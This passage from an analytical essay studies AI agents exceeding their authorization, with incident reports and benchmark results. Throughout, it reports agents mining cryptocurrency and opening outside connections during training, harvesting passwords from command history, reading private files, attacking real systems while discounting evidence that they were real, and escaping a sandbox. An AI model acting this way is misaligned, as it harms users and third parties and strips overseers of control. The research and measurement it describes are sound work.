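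The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, always when the model was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the activity itself. It had opened a connection to an outside address, which could let someone bypass the firewall, and had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining.

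The developers call these acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. They also write that the agents weren't prompted to do them and didn't need to for their tasks. Their phrase combines two different explanations, because an instrumental act is a means that the agent pursues on purpose, whereas a side effect serves no purpose.

The acts can be called instrumental because computing power, money and an open connection would help with almost any goal. Omohundro's chess robot sought the first two. It matters little that the tasks didn't require them, since a second search is often unnecessary too and can still improve the odds. But the resources should have been of some use. The developers don't describe ROME buying anything with the mined coins, or any other way the coins could have helped it write better code. The outside connection is easier to explain, because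 an agent in a closed environment might need one to fetch missing software, but the developers don't describe such a use either.

In a later incident, a model's search for money was clearly instrumental. During a cybersecurity exercise in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a software package. This required an account, and the account required an email address. Anthropic reports that the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register the address. When this failed, it found a free email service instead.

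The acts could instead have been by-products of training a model to run commands freely. During reinforcement learning, a model tries out varied behaviour, and a reward for completing the task may not penalise its other actions on the server. ROME's training data also included terminal sessions posted on developer forums and about a million code repositories. These probably contained mining scripts and instructions for remote connections, which a model could reproduce even if it had no use for the result.

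This second explanation fits the published account better, mainly because nothing in the account links the mining to a task. But the account doesn't quote the model's reasoning, which might have shown a link. The developers could also compare attempts at the same task. If attempts with mining scored no higher than the others, and mining didn't become more common during training, it would be unlikely that the model had learned to mine to improve its score.

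### Overstepping on tasks that didn't require it

Incidents like these don't show how often agents overstep. To measure this, Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, then created the other 242 by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation.

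Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum, but posting there from the user's account is on the list. The agent can always complete the task without the listed actions, though the test environment doesn't block them. It can also ask a simulated user for permission, but the user refuses any listed action.

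Zhang and colleagues did 6,864 runs with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and run it in a loop). A judge model checked them for overstepping and agreed with a human on 97 of 100. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent overstepped.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
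| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because every task derives from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and 118 of the tasks contain a malicious message from a third party. In matched pairs of tasks, however, agents overstepped less often with a malicious message (17.6% of runs) than with an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or a convenient shortcut (23.5%).

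Overstepping did not visibly improve completion rates overall. Agents completed the task in 91.9% of the runs in which they overstepped and 92.2% of the others. Overstepping may still have helped on particular tasks where an agent was stuck.

Each agent also tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of agent-task pairs would have included at least one overstep, but only 24.3% did. This looks more like consistent misjudgment of certain situations than a general urge that appears at random.

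### More exploring without more overstepping

In AuthorizationBench, reasoning effort made almost no difference overall to how often models overstepped. Models usually search more at higher effort, so if a single tendency to acquire whatever might help caused both behaviors, overstepping should rise too. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative case. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that on software repairs it tried to look up existing solutions far more often at extra-high effort than at low effort, but in AuthorizationBench its rate of overstepping fell by 3.1 points as effort rose. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose by 3.4 points. The two studies used very different tasks, but the results are some evidence that searching and overstepping don't share a single cause.

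At high effort in the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 35-step limit in 43% of its runs, often because it kept exploring instead of finishing. It completed 60.8% of the tasks, compared with 92.3% at low effort. In one task, the user asked it to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. It inspected the running programs, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, and it was still exploring when it ran out of steps.

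This is a clear case of a model gathering far more information than a question needs and going beyond the access the user had given it. Yet in the same harness, Gemini overstepped less often at high effort (16.8%) than at low effort (19.9%). The benchmark's scoring may partly explain this. A run counts as overstepping only if the agent does something on that task's list, so an agent can read widely without affecting its score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses unlisted acts. They also don't report reading and acting separately, so we can learn little about excess reading from their rates.

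### Asking the user first

Agents that asked the user a question before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking is also a way to gather information, and for an agent that wants to stay within its authorization, the user's answer may be more useful than anything in the files. An agent that gathers more information this way could be less likely to take access it wasn't given.

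The timing of the questions makes the comparison hard to interpret. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user something. In 214 of them, it asked only after it had first overstepped, so the question can't have been an attempt to get permission for that act.

In a stricter comparison based on the published figures, agents that asked before any overstep went on to overstep in 99 of 2,034 runs (4.9%). Agents overstepped in 1,216 of the other 4,830 runs (25.2%). This comparison is biased in favour of asking, because an agent that oversteps at its first opportunity has little chance to ask beforehand. Agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. Researchers could test whether asking itself reduces overstepping by randomly assigning some agents to ask before they act.

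Even if asking helps in the benchmark, it may help less in practice, because the simulated user never approves a listed action and real people often do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their request. One group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing for each whether to allow the agent to act, forbid it, or have it ask every time.

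They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the excessive actions the group faced, 148 (about 60%) went through, and people had personally approved 133 of those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything is unlikely to catch the few harmful ones.

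### How much the surrounding software matters

A written limit can restrain agents that would not infer one, as in Lim and Neo's test with a locked file. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* with harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also contains the only copy of some important passwords. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped more often without the passage. The rate rose from zero to 17.1% of scenarios when it ran the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

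The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues also built a set of 500 scenarios that varied in several other ways. On these, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that didn't mention the limits and 11.8% of those that stated them, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Results on the smaller set also varied between versions of the test. Without the passage, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios in one version and 6.6% in another.

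On the larger set, the product that ran the model often mattered more than the model itself.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues say OpenHands' rates are low because it asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other products, so its low rates weren't simply a result of doing less. With differences this large, a model's rate of overstepping can't be treated as a trait fixed by training.

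But AuthorizationBench found almost the opposite. Average overstepping rates ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7% across its three harnesses, and from 15.4% to 23.7% across its four models. Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped about 17% of the time in both OpenHands and Anthropic's own harness. The two studies used different tasks, models and software versions, any of which could explain the disagreement. The claim that software matters more than the model is well supported for Qu and colleagues' scenarios, but it isn't a general rule.

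### Reading too much and doing too much

Qu and colleagues count any unauthorized change, but they count unauthorized reading only if it's from a sensitive place, such as stored keys or the user's command history. They published a breakdown by scenario type for one repeat of the test, with 11 combinations of product and model. Adding the results across these combinations gives a rough comparison of reading with acting.

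| Type of scenario | Mainly reading or acting | Runs with an overstep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring a network | Reading | 1 of 165 (0.6%) |
| Collecting credentials | Reading, sometimes followed by use | 43 of 330 (13%) |
| Destroying data | Acting | 18 of 275 (7%) |
| Deleting too much in a cleanup | Acting | 64 of 275 (23%) |
| Bypassing a safety check | Acting | 89 of 330 (27%) |
| Changing settings | Acting | 63 of 220 (29%) |

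Scenarios about personal data had a still higher rate, 41%, but could involve reading the data, disclosing it or both. In the other scenarios, the most common problems were changes the agent made rather than information it collected. An excessive tendency to gather information would be more likely to produce the reverse. However, the comparison between scenario types is only suggestive, because some may have been more tempting than others.

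In some runs, agents gained access through what they read. A user asked Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, to deploy a service. The agent searched the user's command history, found an old database password, added it to the deployment settings and completed the job. Anthropic also recorded an agent that met an authentication error and searched systematically for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

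Both searches had an obvious purpose. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It distinguishes this from a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, and says it doesn't currently see that in practice. The distinction matters for safety, but instrumental convergence covers both cases, because a password is equally useful whether the user assigned the goal or the agent already had it.

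Claude Code's safeguards also treat most reading as less dangerous than acting. In the mode Anthropic describes, the agent can read and search files with its built-in tools without review, because those tools can't change anything. A second model reviews riskier actions and is supposed to block any scan of stored credentials. This boundary makes sense if the main concern is damage, but a model could still read many private files that its task didn't require.

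### When the goal requires crossing a line

If agents take extra access as a means to an end, they should take it more often when nothing else will work. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security exercises that an agent can complete only by doing something its instructions forbid. Eight models crossed the stated boundary in 13% to 66% of runs. In AuthorizationBench, where an agent could always finish legitimately, the highest rate for any configuration was 26.6%.

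An instrumental account predicts that difference, but the comparison is loose because the studies tested different models. Caldwell and colleagues had also asked theirs to probe systems for weaknesses, which may have made crossing a boundary seem more acceptable. They describe their rates as an upper bound on what the same agents would do if a permitted route existed. Running each exercise with and without such a route would show how much the need for access matters.

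Caldwell and colleagues also ran every exercise without restrictions, to measure ability separately. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percentage points more of the unrestricted exercises than Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the restricted exercises, the share of runs in which it stayed within the restrictions was 35.6 points higher. A model can therefore be better than another at gaining access and less inclined to take it without permission. A simple version of the convergence argument, in which more capable agents acquire more access because they see more uses for it, doesn't predict this.

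### Information that the models disregarded

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. They spent hours working out how to get in and were much less careful about checking whether they should.

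When Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. In decision theory, information has no value to an agent that would act the same way whatever it learned. An agent that only wants to complete the exercise, and would take the same step either way, therefore has no reason to find out whether the target is real, but one that also wants to avoid harming strangers has a very strong reason. The model's neglect of the question suggests that possible harm had little influence on its choices. Clearer evidence didn't meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof.

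An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it realized its mistake, but when Anthropic reran parts of the episode, it usually continued attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but almost never questioned its assumption that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

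The three models checked these points selectively, which fits better with seeking information to complete the exercise than with a general desire for it. A general desire would have led all three to check carefully. But usefulness doesn't explain why the research model gathered the right evidence and then misread it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

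### Lower rates in newer models

In Anthropic's tests, newer Claude models act against outside systems much less often than Mythos 5 did. In a simulation of elements of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. An outside tester still saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

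Changes in training may explain part of the fall. Anthropic didn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but found that adding more reinforcement learning exercises aimed at good conduct reduced it. Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rates imply for real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Testing the same models for needless searches would show whether those searches became less common too, as they should if both behaviours come from a single tendency to acquire whatever might help.
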